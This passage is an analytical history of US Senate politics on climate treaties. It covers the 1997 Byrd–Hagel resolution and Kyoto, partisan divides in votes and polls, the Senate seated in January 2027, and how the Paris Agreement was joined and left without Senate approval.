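In paragraph 2, senators asked that any agreement sent to them come with a detailed explanation of the laws and regulations needed to carry it out and an analysis of its costs. They had this information on ozone in 1988, when the EPA's proposed rule was already public. On carbon dioxide they had neither a rule nor a cost estimate. Janet Yellen, who chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, had just told Congress that the administration's attempt to model the costs had failed.

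The resolution also called it "desirable" for the Senate's leaders to appoint a bipartisan group to monitor the negotiations. The June version did not include this passage. Because the passage appears only in the preamble, it created no group by itself. The final section directed the secretary of the Senate to send the president a copy of the resolution.

### Two hours of debate

The Senate debated the resolution for two hours on a Friday morning, and the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) reports the debate in full. Byrd believed that human activity was probably warming the planet and that governments should act at once, but he objected that the Berlin Mandate had given developing countries a "free pass". He cited forecasts that China's coal use would rise by 111% between 1995 and 2015, against 22% for the United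 States, and that China's emissions would overtake America's by 2015 (they did so around 2006). He argued that new power stations there would run for decades and would cost far more to clean up afterwards than to build well.

He also feared for American jobs, as did the trade unions. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, estimated that the treaty would eliminate between 1.25 million and 1.5 million jobs. A study by the Energy Department's Argonne laboratory suggested that the steel industry alone could lose 100,000 jobs and 30% of its production as factories moved to countries without emissions limits. Other estimates quoted that morning ranged from 250,000 jobs in total to 600,000 a year. Because the estimates varied so widely, they are better evidence of what senators feared than of the effect Kyoto would have had on jobs.

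Supporters of a treaty voted for the resolution too. John Kerry, who managed the time for senators with doubts about the wording, said it was about "negotiating tactics" and how to reduce emissions, not whether to. Patty Murray thanked Byrd for strengthening the American bargaining position. Max Baucus said that Wirth had called Byrd's approach "largely on the button".

Several of these senators first asked Byrd to explain the developing-country condition. He told Jeff Bingaman and John Chafee that each country should accept binding targets suited to its level of industrialization, and that the commitments did not have to be identical. Other senators interpreted the condition differently.

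| Senator | What the condition meant for developing countries | Position on a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Byrd (Democrat) | Binding targets agreed at Kyoto, starting when rich countries' targets did but possibly modest at first | For, on these terms |
| John Kerry (Democrat) | A reasonable schedule, with extra years for countries short of money or technology | For |
| Joseph Lieberman (Democrat) | Numerical targets before the end of the period; rich countries could start first | For |
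| Trent Lott (Republican) | The same regulations at the same time | Against the treaty as it stood |
| Jon Kyl (Republican) | Unclear; a shared timetable with lax limits would not be enough | Against binding limits on the United States |
| James Inhofe (Republican) | The resolution did not go far enough | Against, whatever happened to the resolution |

Near the end of the debate, Kerry said that nothing in the resolution was inconsistent with the Berlin Mandate. Byrd replied that it was inconsistent, as he had intended, and Kerry corrected himself. Byrd had warned earlier that he would join in killing the treaty if it came back with developing countries "off the hook".

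The resolution's two leading sponsors, Byrd and Hagel, also disagreed about costs. The main tool for meeting its second condition was emissions trading, which lets a country meet part of its target by paying for cheaper cuts abroad. Byrd and Kerry thought trading could protect American industry, but Hagel opposed it in any form.

The vote was 95–0. Four Democrats and one Republican were absent, and three of the five were sponsors.

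### Kyoto against the conditions

In October 1997 Clinton announced that the United States would not accept binding obligations unless key developing countries participated meaningfully. This condition was looser than Byrd's test, because "meaningful" participation did not have to include a target. In Kyoto that December, negotiators considered an article letting developing countries volunteer for limits, but they dropped it when China, India and others objected.

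The protocol did not meet the first condition under any interpretation senators had given it. It set binding targets for developed countries only (Ackerman (1998), in *Global Climate Change*). Article 10 restated everyone's existing duties "without introducing any new commitments" for countries outside Annex I. Developing countries could earn money from projects that reduced emissions through the clean development mechanism, but they accepted no ceiling or schedule. Even Lieberman's generous interpretation required numerical targets for them before the end of the first period, 2008 to 2012. Kerry, who was in Kyoto, judged that the Senate would not approve the agreement.

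It is much harder to say whether Kyoto would have caused serious economic harm, because official forecasts differed so much that senators could choose one to support the conclusion they preferred. The United States had to bring its average emissions over those five years to 7% below the 1990 level, which was stricter than the return to 1990 levels that Clinton had proposed in October. In exchange, American negotiators won emissions trading, which many European governments had resisted. In July 1998 the administration estimated the cost at $7 billion to $12 billion a year, with a carbon price of $14 to $23 a ton, if international trading worked well. That October the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical agency, estimated a carbon price of $67 to $348 a ton, with the highest price applying if the United States made the whole cut at home.

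Paragraph 2 never came into play, because it applied to agreements submitted to the Senate.

### A signature without a submission

In early 1998 the administration said it would neither sign Kyoto nor submit it to the Senate until after further talks later that year. At those talks, in Buenos Aires in November, Argentina promised to adopt a voluntary target and Kazakhstan said it wanted to join the countries with binding ones. The United States signed on 12 November. Gore said the signature imposed no obligations and repeated that the administration would not submit the protocol without meaningful participation by key developing countries.

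Signing had some diplomatic value because governments had yet to write the rules for emissions trading and for counting the carbon that forests absorb, and a signatory could argue more credibly for the rules it wanted. But the Byrd–Hagel resolution had advised the president not to *sign* an agreement like this one. In *Why the Kyoto Signing Signals Disregard For Congress*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Schaefer and Antonelli (1998) treated the signature as an affront to Congress.

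Some in Congress also suspected that officials would carry out the protocol without Senate approval. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record in October 1997 alleged that the administration believed it could impose a list of fuel taxes and fees under existing laws. Starting in 1998, Congress added provisions to spending laws that barred agencies from using the funds to implement Kyoto before the Senate approved it.

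China and India did not accept targets, and Clinton left office in January 2001 without submitting the protocol to the Senate. He thereby avoided a defeat that would have shown other governments that there was no point in waiting for the United States. Senators also never had to vote on an actual treaty, so the 95–0 vote remained the only one anybody could cite.

Within two months of taking office, George W. Bush cited the Byrd–Hagel vote as evidence of a clear consensus against the protocol. In a letter of 13 March 2001 to Hagel and three other Republican senators, he opposed Kyoto because it "exempts 80 percent of the world" and would seriously harm the economy. These objections matched the resolution's two conditions. In the same letter he abandoned a campaign promise to regulate carbon dioxide from American power plants, which the resolution had not addressed. In June he called the protocol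 "fatally flawed". He did not propose a replacement with binding limits for China.

Other governments learned that an American signature did not ensure ratification, after they had accepted trading and other flexible rules largely to accommodate the United States. Kyoto could take effect only once countries with 55% of the developed world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had joined, and the United States alone had about 36%. Without it, the remaining countries needed Russia, which used its position to bargain, and the protocol did not enter into force until February 2005. Still, other governments had fair warning, because the Senate had published its conditions five months before Kyoto and the president had said repeatedly that he would not submit the protocol as it stood.

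### What the 95 votes meant

Byrd's conduct fits the idea that the resolution was an instruction to negotiators. He wrote a condition that a treaty could satisfy, said that modest first steps would be enough, and discussed ways to help poorer countries meet it. At least one Republican, Frank Murkowski of Alaska, took a similar position. He said that if developing countries could not be brought in by December, Kyoto might at least produce a road map towards commitments by all.

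In practice, the condition came close to a veto. The negotiators had been working for two years under the Berlin Mandate, which exempted more than a hundred countries. To meet the Senate's terms, they would have had to persuade those countries to give up their exemption within months, and China had refused to do so throughout the talks. Hagel told the Senate that the treaty under negotiation could not pass either test, and he presented the resolution as a rejection of the administration's position.

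The resolution was also easy to support. It was nonbinding, and it did not commit senators to back a treaty that met its conditions. Kerry described its backers as a "strange hybrid" that included senators who wanted no treaty at all. A Democrat could vote for it to improve the treaty, even as a Republican did so to stop the treaty altogether. The Senate had approved the 1992 convention in much the same way, with each side expecting the text to produce a different result.

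The list of sponsors gives a better estimate than the final tally. Even with every Democrat in favor, a treaty would have needed 22 Republican votes to reach 67. Only ten Republicans had declined to sponsor Byrd–Hagel, and one of them, Kyl, opposed binding limits altogether. So at least 12 Republican sponsors would have had to agree that the treaty met their conditions and then vote for it.

Republicans' statements that morning make this look difficult. Thirteen of them spoke or put statements in the Record. By my count, ten questioned the science of climate change, and only Chafee clearly accepted the case for binding measures. Commitments from China would have answered Byrd's objection, but not the objection that there was no proven problem to solve.

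### Could any version of Kyoto have passed?

Scholars disagree about whether the Clinton administration missed a chance to negotiate a treaty the Senate would accept. Negotiators usually seek terms that their own legislature will approve, but the Americans in Kyoto did not. *Why the United States Did Not Become a Party to the Kyoto Protocol* (Jon Hovi, Detlef Sprinz and Guri Bang, 2012) investigates why, using interviews with 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers. It tests three explanations: that delegations thought the Senate was bluffing, that Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weaker one with it, and that Clinton and Gore had given up on Senate approval and wanted an agreement that made them look good on climate. The last explanation received the most support.

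Officials interviewed years later may be influenced by hindsight, and they may prefer to remember a defeat as inevitable. But if the finding is right, nobody seriously tried to write a treaty that could win Senate approval, so the US failure to ratify Kyoto is weak evidence of how such a treaty would fare.

David Victor's *The Collapse of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) argues that American emissions had grown so much since 1990 that the country could not meet its target at home in time without great expense. The cheap alternative was to buy surplus allowances from Russia and Ukraine, whose emissions had collapsed along with their economies. That would have meant asking senators to approve large payments abroad for cuts that had already happened. On this argument, adding China to the treaty would not have rescued it, because the obstacle was the American target.

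A weaker American target might have met Victor's objection, and a modest emissions ceiling for China might have met Byrd's. But China probably would not have agreed to a ceiling in 1997, when its emissions per person were so low, and European governments probably would not have accepted a weaker American target either. There may have been no terms that both the Senate and other countries would have accepted.

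No president has sent the Senate a treaty with binding limits on carbon dioxide for both the United States and China, so this view has not been tested directly. The closest test came in 2022, when the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, which sets binding limits on HFCs for both countries, though China's cuts start a decade after those of the United States. But Kigali also had domestic advantages that Kyoto lacked.

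## Climate partisanship and the view that two-thirds is out of reach

Robert Byrd's conditions for a climate treaty made sense only if senators would judge the treaty by its terms. On a more pessimistic view, the terms now matter very little, because almost no Republicans will vote for any climate treaty and neither party has held two-thirds of the Senate by itself since the mid-1960s. If that view is right, the Senate won't approve even a treaty that limits China's emissions and keeps American costs low.

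The parties are very far apart on climate, but most measures of the split come from votes on domestic laws and from opinion polls. The few treaty votes of recent decades have been more mixed.

### How far apart the parties are

The longest record comes from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that has scored members of Congress from 0 to 100 since 1970. A score is roughly the share of selected votes on which a member took the group's side. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, found that most members had mixed records in 1969–70 and that Democrats scored only modestly higher on average. By 2015–16 most members were close to 0 or 100.

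On the League of Conservation Voters' environmental scorecard, Senate Republicans averaged 14% and Democrats 96% in 2016 (Society of Environmental Journalists, *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*). In 2017 the averages were 1% and 93% (Eos, *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*). In 2025, 21 of the 53 Republican senators scored 0%, and Susan Collins had the highest Republican score, 31% (League of Conservation Voters, *National Environmental Scorecard 2025*).

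These scores exaggerate the divide, because the experts who choose the votes usually leave out measures that nearly everyone supports. They also include votes with little connection to climate. The 34 Senate votes scored in 2025 included seven on nominees, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *LCV's 2025 National Environmental Scorecard Highlights Congressional Republicans' Efforts* (2026). The league isn't neutral, and has endorsed every Democratic presidential nominee since 1980. The averages also change with the choice of votes. The Republican average across both chambers rose from 8% in 2018 to just under 13% in 2019, according to The Hill's *Both parties see gains on environmental scorecard*.

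A senator with a low score may still vote for a treaty. Mitch McConnell and Shelley Moore Capito both scored 3 in 2025, three years after voting for the Kigali Amendment.

Voters have also become more divided by party, though later than their senators. Since 1997, Gallup has asked samples of about 1,000 adults when the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows the share in each party who said they had already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and the latest come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

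| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 12 |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |

In the year of the Byrd–Hagel vote, Republican and Democratic voters hardly differed on whether warming had begun. In 2001 a narrow majority of Republicans still attributed warming mainly to human activity. By 2026, 28% of Republicans did, compared with 90% of Democrats. That year 6% of Republicans worried about warming a great deal.

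Republican voters are less hostile to international cooperation than these figures suggest. Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, surveyed 3,524 adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2026. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% supported American participation in international climate efforts, as did 68% of those under 30. However, "international efforts" could mean anything from attending conferences to accepting a binding limit, and the question did not mention costs.

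### Three climate bills

Votes on laws to limit greenhouse gases are closer to the choice senators would face on a treaty. In October 2003 the Senate rejected a bill by John McCain and Joseph Lieberman, 43–55. The bill would have returned emissions from much of the economy to their 2000 level by 2010 and let companies trade emissions allowances. Six Republicans voted for it, and ten Democrats, including Byrd, voted against it.

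A more ambitious bill by Lieberman and the Republican John Warner reached the floor in June 2008. The motion to end debate failed 48 to 36, 12 votes short of the 60 it needed. Seven Republicans voted yes and four Democrats voted no. Six absent senators, including both presidential candidates, said they would have voted yes. Their votes would have raised the total to 54, but several of the Democrats who voted to end debate were unwilling to pass the bill as written.

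The House passed a similar bill 219–212 in June 2009, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats opposed. The Senate never voted on it, and Democratic leaders gave up the effort in July 2010.

Many Democrats from coal, oil and manufacturing states opposed these bills, so the votes did not yet follow party lines closely. But even if every Democrat had voted in favour, the Republican votes of 2003 or 2008 would have left the Senate well short of 67. In August 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, with no Republican votes in either house. The law relied on subsidies and did not cap emissions.

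### Money, geography and leaders

Researchers explain the split in several ways, and the explanations imply different things about whether it could close.

Dunlap and colleagues stress organised opposition from a network of fossil-fuel companies, business groups, conservative think tanks and media, which became more active after Barack Obama's election because its members feared both a national climate law and a treaty. In 2009, groups funded by conservative donors, including Charles and David Koch, steered Tea Party protests towards opposing the climate bill. The share of Republicans who thought global warming had begun fell from 42% in 2008 to 29% in 2010. The campaign probably contributed to this decline, but belief also fell among Democrats, from 76% to 70%, and the country was in a deep recession.

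Campaign donations are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Karol reports that in 1990 oil and gas donors gave 62% of their contributions to Republicans and coal donors gave 59%, and that both industries later shifted their giving overwhelmingly to the party. But companies often give to politicians who already agree with them, and the gap in congressional voting was well established by 1990.

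Another possible explanation for the partisan split on climate is that the parties simply represent places with different economies. In 1971–72, energy and mining provided a slightly larger share of jobs in Democratic areas than in Republican ones. By 2015–16, the share was three times as large in Republican areas as in Democratic ones, and the proportion of congressional Republicans who came from the South had risen from 16% to 45%.

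Sorting by region moved seats from one party to the other, but it doesn't explain why the two parties now represent the same state so differently. If it were the main cause of the partisan gap, a Republican and a Democrat from the same state should vote much alike. Karol compared such pairs in every Congress from 1969 to 2016 and found them about as far apart as the parties in the whole Senate. In 2025 the two senators from Wisconsin scored 97 and 0.

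The remaining explanation is that voters take their views from party leaders, and the order of events supports it. Most Republicans in the Byrd–Hagel debate questioned the science when their voters barely differed from Democratic voters on climate. Leaders also moved before voters on abortion. Republican voters were slightly more likely than Democratic voters to favour abortion rights until the mid-1980s.

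The gap between the parties was also wider among people with more education. In the Gallup polls of 2009–16, Republicans and Democrats differed by 29 points on whether warming had begun among people without a degree, and by 45 points among those with one. This is evidence against the idea that Republicans doubted climate change because they knew little about it. Educated voters probably follow politics more closely and know better what their party thinks. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2016) opens with an example of a politician signaling his party's view, the snowball that James Inhofe brought to the Senate floor in February 2015.

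Leaders also face pressure from primary voters. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who accepted the science and proposed a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary by more than two to one. Mike Castle, one of the eight House Republicans who had voted for the 2009 bill, lost a Senate primary in Delaware the same year. Other issues hurt both men, but their colleagues could conclude that supporting climate action risked defeat in a primary.

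Party leaders' signals best fit the timing of the partisan split, and donors and activists help explain why leaders kept sending them. If those signals sustain the split, a Republican president who wanted a climate treaty could quickly persuade many senators to support it. If donors and primary voters now enforce the party's position, even that president might struggle.

### Is it climate, or treaties?

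Republicans have also voted down treaties that had nothing to do with climate. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty 48–51, with only four Republicans in favour. Opponents argued that the United States could not detect small foreign tests or be sure of its own weapons without testing. Sixty-two senators had signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, which showed that the treaty lacked the support it needed, but the leaders failed to agree on a delay. Republicans therefore opposed a major treaty almost as a bloc well before the parties were as divided on climate as they are now.

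The New START treaty with Russia, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, passed 71–26 in December 2010. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, after Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. The Senate had approved earlier treaties of this type by much wider margins: START I by 93–6 in 1992, START II by 87–4 in 1996 and the Moscow Treaty by 95–0 in 2003. Republican support had fallen from near unanimity to a third of those voting, although the subject had hardly changed.

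The UN disability convention is the strongest evidence against the view that good terms are enough. It drew heavily on the Americans with Disabilities Act, which George H. W. Bush had signed in 1990, and its supporters expected it to require no new American laws. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader disabled in the Second World War, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to support it. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61–38 for the convention, five votes short of two-thirds, with eight Republicans in favour. Opponents warned that a UN committee might interfere with parents who homeschooled their children. The vote also counts against the view that prior domestic agreement secures approval, because Congress had settled the policy 22 years earlier.

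Some treaties never reach a Senate vote. In July 2012, opponents of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea announced that 34 Republicans would vote no, which was enough to block it. Although the navy and much of American industry wanted the treaty, its supporters gave up on a vote.

Presidents have submitted fewer treaties, and the Senate has approved fewer. It approved more than 150 in George W. Bush's eight years and about ten in Obama's first four. Part of that drop came from obstruction by very few senators. Rand Paul's objections over financial privacy helped hold up tax treaties for most of the 2010s, but when the Senate voted on four of them in July 2019, each got more than 90 votes.

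Other treaties still pass easily. The Senate approved NATO membership for Montenegro 97–2 in 2017 and for Finland and Sweden 95–1 in 2022, and it approved a tax treaty with Chile 95–2 in 2023. Republicans mostly resist agreements they see as letting international bodies or foreign governments constrain American policy. Many see climate treaties this way, and also object to the regulation such treaties would require.

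### The Senate of January 2027

Republicans held 53 Senate seats before the November 2026 elections, according to *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026). Democrats then won seats in states they do not usually win, including Texas, Kansas and Alaska. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) puts their new total at 56, including two senators who caucus with the party. That leaves 44 Republicans (Thomas, 2026, *Mary Peltola projected to flip Alaska Senate seat, giving Democrats 56-44 majority*).

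With all 100 senators voting, a treaty that every Democrat supported would need 11 Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators, to reach 67 votes. Ending debate would take only four Republicans. A treaty that every Republican supported would need 23 Democrats to pass.

Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar is leaving to become governor of Minnesota, and an appointee will hold her seat until a special election in November 2027, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota’s next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026). Either Klobuchar or the outgoing governor, Tim Walz, also a Democrat, will make the appointment, so the party balance is unlikely to change. Even a vacancy would not change the number of Republicans required, because 99 senators would need 66 votes and Democrats would have 55.

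Past votes give a rough idea of how hard it is to win a quarter of the Republicans. The last column applies the share of Republicans who voted yes in each vote to the 44 who will sit in January.

| Vote | Result | Republicans in favour | Share | Equivalent among 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty, 1999 | 48–51 | 4 of 55 | 7% | 3 |
| McCain–Lieberman climate bill, 2003 | 43–55 | 6 of 51 | 12% | 5 |
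| Lieberman–Warner climate bill, 2008 (to end debate) | 48–36 | 7 of 39 | 18% | 8 |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 13 of 39 | 33% | 15 |
| Disability convention, 2012 | 61–38 | 8 of 46 | 17% | 8 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 69–27 | 21 of 48 | 44% | 19 |

Only Republican support at the level that New START and Kigali received would be enough to reach two-thirds. The Republican support for either climate bill would fall far short even if every Democrat voted in favor, and ten Democrats defected in 2003.

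The comparison is probably too generous, because the Republicans most open to such votes have been leaving. Collins, who lost in Maine, had supported both climate bills, New START and the disability convention. Replacing her with a Democrat means a treaty needs one fewer Republican vote, but it also removes one of the Republicans most likely to vote yes, so a treaty's supporters gain nothing. Dan Sullivan's defeat in Alaska helps them more, since he had opposed Kigali.

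This Senate is unlikely to receive a climate treaty anyway. Its term ends in January 2029, as does that of President Donald Trump, who is withdrawing the country from the UNFCCC. *Democrats Signal US Return to Global Climate Talks* (Berwyn 2026) reported that a congressional delegation at the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026 said it hoped to rebuild American credibility. A Democratic president elected in 2028 could try to ratify a treaty, but would need the votes of a Senate whose membership is not yet known.

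### Votes that still cross party lines

Those who think a treaty is still possible reply that Republicans object to policies presented as climate policy but will often accept the same policies as trade or industrial policy. The best evidence is from 2022, when none of the 50 Republican senators voted for the Inflation Reduction Act in August, but 21 voted in September for the Kigali Amendment, which promised exports. If party loyalty settled every climate vote, the two results should have been similar.

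Trade agreements show the same thing on a larger scale. In January 2020 the Senate voted 89–10 to pass the law implementing the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement. The agreement commits its members to carry out several environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol but not the Paris Agreement. Some of the Democrats who voted no complained that it did nothing about climate change. Some Republicans have since gone further. Bill Cassidy, who scored 0 in 2025, has sponsored a fee on imports from countries whose factories pollute more than American ones.

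Describing a climate measure differently can win it only limited support. The climate bills of 2008 and 2009 also had trade provisions, but they attracted few Republicans. Those provisions would have made importers of goods from countries without comparable controls buy allowances. Kigali covered only a small group of chemicals, whereas a treaty on carbon dioxide would affect nearly every power station, vehicle and factory, and many of their owners would expect to lose from it.

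The Kigali vote is therefore enough to reject the claim that Republicans will oppose any treaty that helps the climate, but not the narrower claim that they would oppose any treaty with binding limits on carbon dioxide. Evidence against the narrower claim would be 11 or more Republican senators publicly backing such a treaty, or a domestic law with similar limits, and then winning their next primaries. It would also count against the claim if Republican support depended on the terms, for example if a dozen senators who had rejected one draft accepted another because it bound China. The strongest evidence for the pessimists' view would be a cheap treaty that bound China and had industry's support but still got only a handful of Republican votes.

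## Paris and the view that presidents can act without the Senate

Barack Obama's administration did not expect 67 senators to approve a climate treaty, so it sought an agreement that the president could join without the Senate's approval. Werksman, writing in the Maryland Journal of International Law, describes this as a deliberate response to a Republican-controlled Senate. Other governments knew about the problem. Groves (2016), in *Paris Climate Promise*, quotes Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who presided over the Paris conference, telling African delegates in June 2015 that they needed a formula that avoided Congress because "if it comes to the Congress, they will refuse."

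On this view, a president can make a real international commitment by promising only what existing treaties, laws and presidential powers already allow. This explains well how the United States joined the Paris Agreement. It explains less about how reliable the American promise was, because the policies behind it changed with the presidency. Both times, they changed at least a year before the country formally left the agreement.

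### Binding procedures and voluntary targets

The Paris Agreement is a treaty under international law, but not every sentence in a treaty creates an obligation. Bodansky (2016) explains in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* that this usually depends on the verb. "Shall" creates an obligation and "should" makes a recommendation, while words such as "recognize" only record what the parties think.

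Most of the binding provisions concern procedure. Each country must prepare a national target, which the agreement calls a "nationally determined contribution", and submit a new one every five years. It must also report its emissions and progress. Each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to achieve it. Obama's target was to cut American emissions in 2025 to 26% to 28% below their 2005 level.

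The European Union wanted a firmer commitment. The United States, China and India had all rejected targets with the legal status of Kyoto's, so the EU could not get a duty to "achieve" the targets. It proposed a duty to "implement" them instead, which would require a government to carry out its plans but would not put it in breach if emissions stayed too high. American negotiators thought the difference was too small to help them, and argued that binding targets would make some countries stay out or promise less. The final text requires countries to pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their targets. The UNFCCC had used the word "aim" for the same purpose.

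The Senate was one reason that Paris lacked binding targets, but China and India also opposed them. Even with 67 reliable votes in the Senate, an American delegation might have failed to get a binding limit on Chinese emissions.

The table shows how the main provisions fitted powers that the president already had.

| Subject | What Paris says | Legal duty? | Existing American authority |
|---|---|---|---|
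| Submitting targets | Each country "shall" prepare and maintain them | Yes | UNFCCC; president's power to exchange information with other governments |
| Meeting targets | Countries "shall pursue" domestic measures with that aim | To pursue measures, not to reach the target | UNFCCC; Clean Air Act |
| Economy-wide targets for rich countries | They "should" adopt them | No | None needed |
| Reporting emissions | Each country "shall" report regularly | Yes | UNFCCC; president's power to exchange information |
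| Aid to poorer countries | Rich countries "shall" provide it, continuing their existing obligations | Yes, but no new duty to pay | UNFCCC |

### One word in Article 4

The agreement nearly exceeded those powers. On 12 December 2015 the French hosts released what they believed was the final draft. Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall" take the lead by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. Earlier drafts had not used "shall", and tired staff had reportedly put it in by mistake (Lederman, 2015, *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*).

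American officials apparently believed that a legal duty of this kind would need approval from both houses of Congress or from two-thirds of the Senate. In October the State Department had told Bob Corker, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that it was not seeking legally binding emissions targets. Secretary of State John Kerry now told the French that Obama could not support the agreement unless the word changed. The French warned that reopening the text could wreck the deal, because India and other countries wanted late changes too. The organisers treated the word as an error and replaced it with "should".

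Other governments had accepted emissions trading at Kyoto largely to accommodate the United States, which then stayed out. In Paris they accepted weaker wording, and the United States joined. They could also see how much an American president could promise without Congress.

### The administration's legal case

Obama joined the Paris Agreement by executive agreement. His adviser Brian Deese told reporters in August 2016 that presidents had used the same authority for "dozens" of earlier agreements, according to The Washington Times (2016). As a recent precedent, the United States had joined the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013 without a Senate vote.

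Wirth (2016), a former State Department lawyer, argues in *Is the Paris Agreement on Climate Change a Legitimate Exercise* that legal authority for Paris could come from an approved treaty, a statute and the president's own powers. The UNFCCC, which the Senate had approved, already required the United States to report emissions, take domestic measures and help poorer countries. The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate greenhouse gases at home. Presidents can also exchange environmental information with other governments on their own authority, as they did in a 1980 agreement with Canada on acid rain.

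John Bellinger, who had been the State Department's legal adviser under George W. Bush, also described this reasoning. He told the Council on Foreign Relations before the conference that the administration probably believed the UNFCCC and the Clean Air Act gave it a good legal basis for some binding provisions.

Lawyers who accept that Obama could join Paris without the Senate disagree about why. Bodansky and Peter Spiro argue that Congress had implicitly approved the agreement. An essay reposted by the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that favours strict limits on federal power, treats Paris as resting on the president's authority alone, which is enough only because the agreement's main commitments are non-binding. Under the second theory, a president would have much less room to accept a binding target.

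Wirth thought the negotiators had been too cautious. American emissions in 2014 were already 9% below the 2005 level, and the Clean Air Act was plausibly enough to reach the 2025 target, so he argued Obama could have accepted a binding target. A 2022 Supreme Court ruling weakened this argument. The Court had already suspended the Clean Power Plan, Obama's main rule for power stations, and it now held that the act did not authorise the plan's approach. With a binding target, the United States might have owed other countries emissions cuts that the EPA lacked the power to order.

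### The case that Paris was a treaty

Opponents replied that an agreement this important belonged in the Senate, whatever verbs it used. Groves, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued before a House committee in February 2016 that Paris was an Article II treaty under all eight factors in Circular 175, the State Department's procedure for classifying agreements. He said that Paris would affect the whole country and, through the Clean Power Plan, state laws, that it would need money from Congress, and that it was formal and had no end date. He added that presidents had usually sent major environmental agreements to the Senate, including those on endangered species, pollution from ships, the ozone layer and hazardous waste, that other countries had treated earlier climate agreements as treaties, and that many members of Congress wanted a vote.

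The argument from past practice is the strongest of these. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds in *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we’ll always have Paris* that George W. Bush concluded 15 environmental executive agreements. By its account, all of them had clear legal authority and none involved commitments on the scale of Paris.

Other parts of the case are weaker. Groves told the committee that the United States was "obligated" to adopt economy-wide targets, a duty Kerry had insisted on removing. The need for money still left the decision with Congress, which could refuse to pay. Obama had pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, and Republicans tried and failed to block the first $500 million. Circular 175 also doesn't specify how many of the factors make an agreement a treaty, or how much each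 should count.

Groves also accused Obama of breaking the assurance officials gave senators in 1992 that later agreements with targets would come to the Senate. The administration answered that the Paris targets were not binding and that the agreement's binding parts repeated duties the Senate had already approved. Groves pointed out that the written assurance referred to "targets and timetables" and made no exception for non-binding ones. He had a good point about what senators in 1992 would have expected, but the assurance was a political promise by an earlier administration, and the Senate had not made it a condition of approving the UNFCCC.

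Congress never took a formal position on whether Paris needed the Senate's consent. Senator Mike Lee and 33 cosponsors backed a resolution calling for a Senate vote on Paris, just enough senators to block a treaty if all 100 voted. Republicans controlled both houses, but according to the Congressional Research Service, neither this resolution nor the others from 2015 that called Paris a treaty went any further. No court has settled the question either. The Competitive Enterprise Institute long urged Donald Trump to send Paris to the Senate so that senators could vote it down, but he never did.

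Testimony published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a different objection, calling a Paris deal without Congress a "charade" in legal terms because it could not change any American's legal obligations. That was largely true, and the administration's legal case depended on it. Obama could join without new legislation because he had promised nothing that required it, which also meant his successor had no new law to repeal.

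### Two exits and a return

Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, handed their countries' documents of acceptance to the UN secretary-general together on 3 September 2016. The Paris Agreement could take effect once 55 countries with 55% of global emissions had joined, and it did so on 4 November, less than eleven months after the conference. The Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years. On 8 November, Americans elected Trump, who had promised to withdraw from the Paris Agreement.

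| Step | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement takes effect for the United States | 4 November 2016 | 19 February 2021 |
| Earliest date for notice | 4 November 2019 | 19 February 2024 |
| Trump announces withdrawal | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| Formal notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Exit | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| Time from announcement to exit | 3 years and 5 months | 1 year and 1 week |
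| Return | 19 February 2021 | None by December 2026 |

In 2017, Trump still faced both delays in Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, which the United Nations quoted in its notification of the second US exit. A country had to wait three years after joining before it could give notice of withdrawal, and then another year before it could leave. The first US exit took effect the day after the 2020 election. The United States was out of the agreement for 107 days, including the 30 days before Joe Biden's new acceptance took effect.

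By January 2025 the three-year bar had expired, so only the one-year notice remained. The bar had protected American membership for most of Trump's first term because Obama joined four and a half months before leaving office. Biden rejoined on his first day, so the three years ran out while he was still president. A president who joins early in their presidency therefore leaves the next president free to give notice at once.

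In 2017, Trump could have left the Paris Agreement faster by withdrawing from its parent treaty, the UNFCCC, which takes one year and ends membership of Paris as well. His officials chose the slower procedure, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* noted at the time, and the United States stayed in the UNFCCC.

### What the exits changed in practice

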